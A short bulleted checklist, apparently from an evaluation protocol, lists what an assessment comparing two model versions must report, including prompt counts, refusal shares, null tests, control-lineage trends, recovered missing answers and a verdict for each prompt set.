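- for each set and version, the number of prompts and samples, the share of refusals and the effective number of answers, before and after filtering for quality
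- the null test, the margin of error and the smallest change the test could detect
- the control lineages, their earlier trends, the scale used and the case for assuming parallel trends
- the requests used to recover missing answers, and the results for both versions
- any evidence from training stages or earlier generations, or a statement that the developer supplied none
- a separate verdict for each prompt set, with the assessor's confidence in it and the evidence that would overturn it
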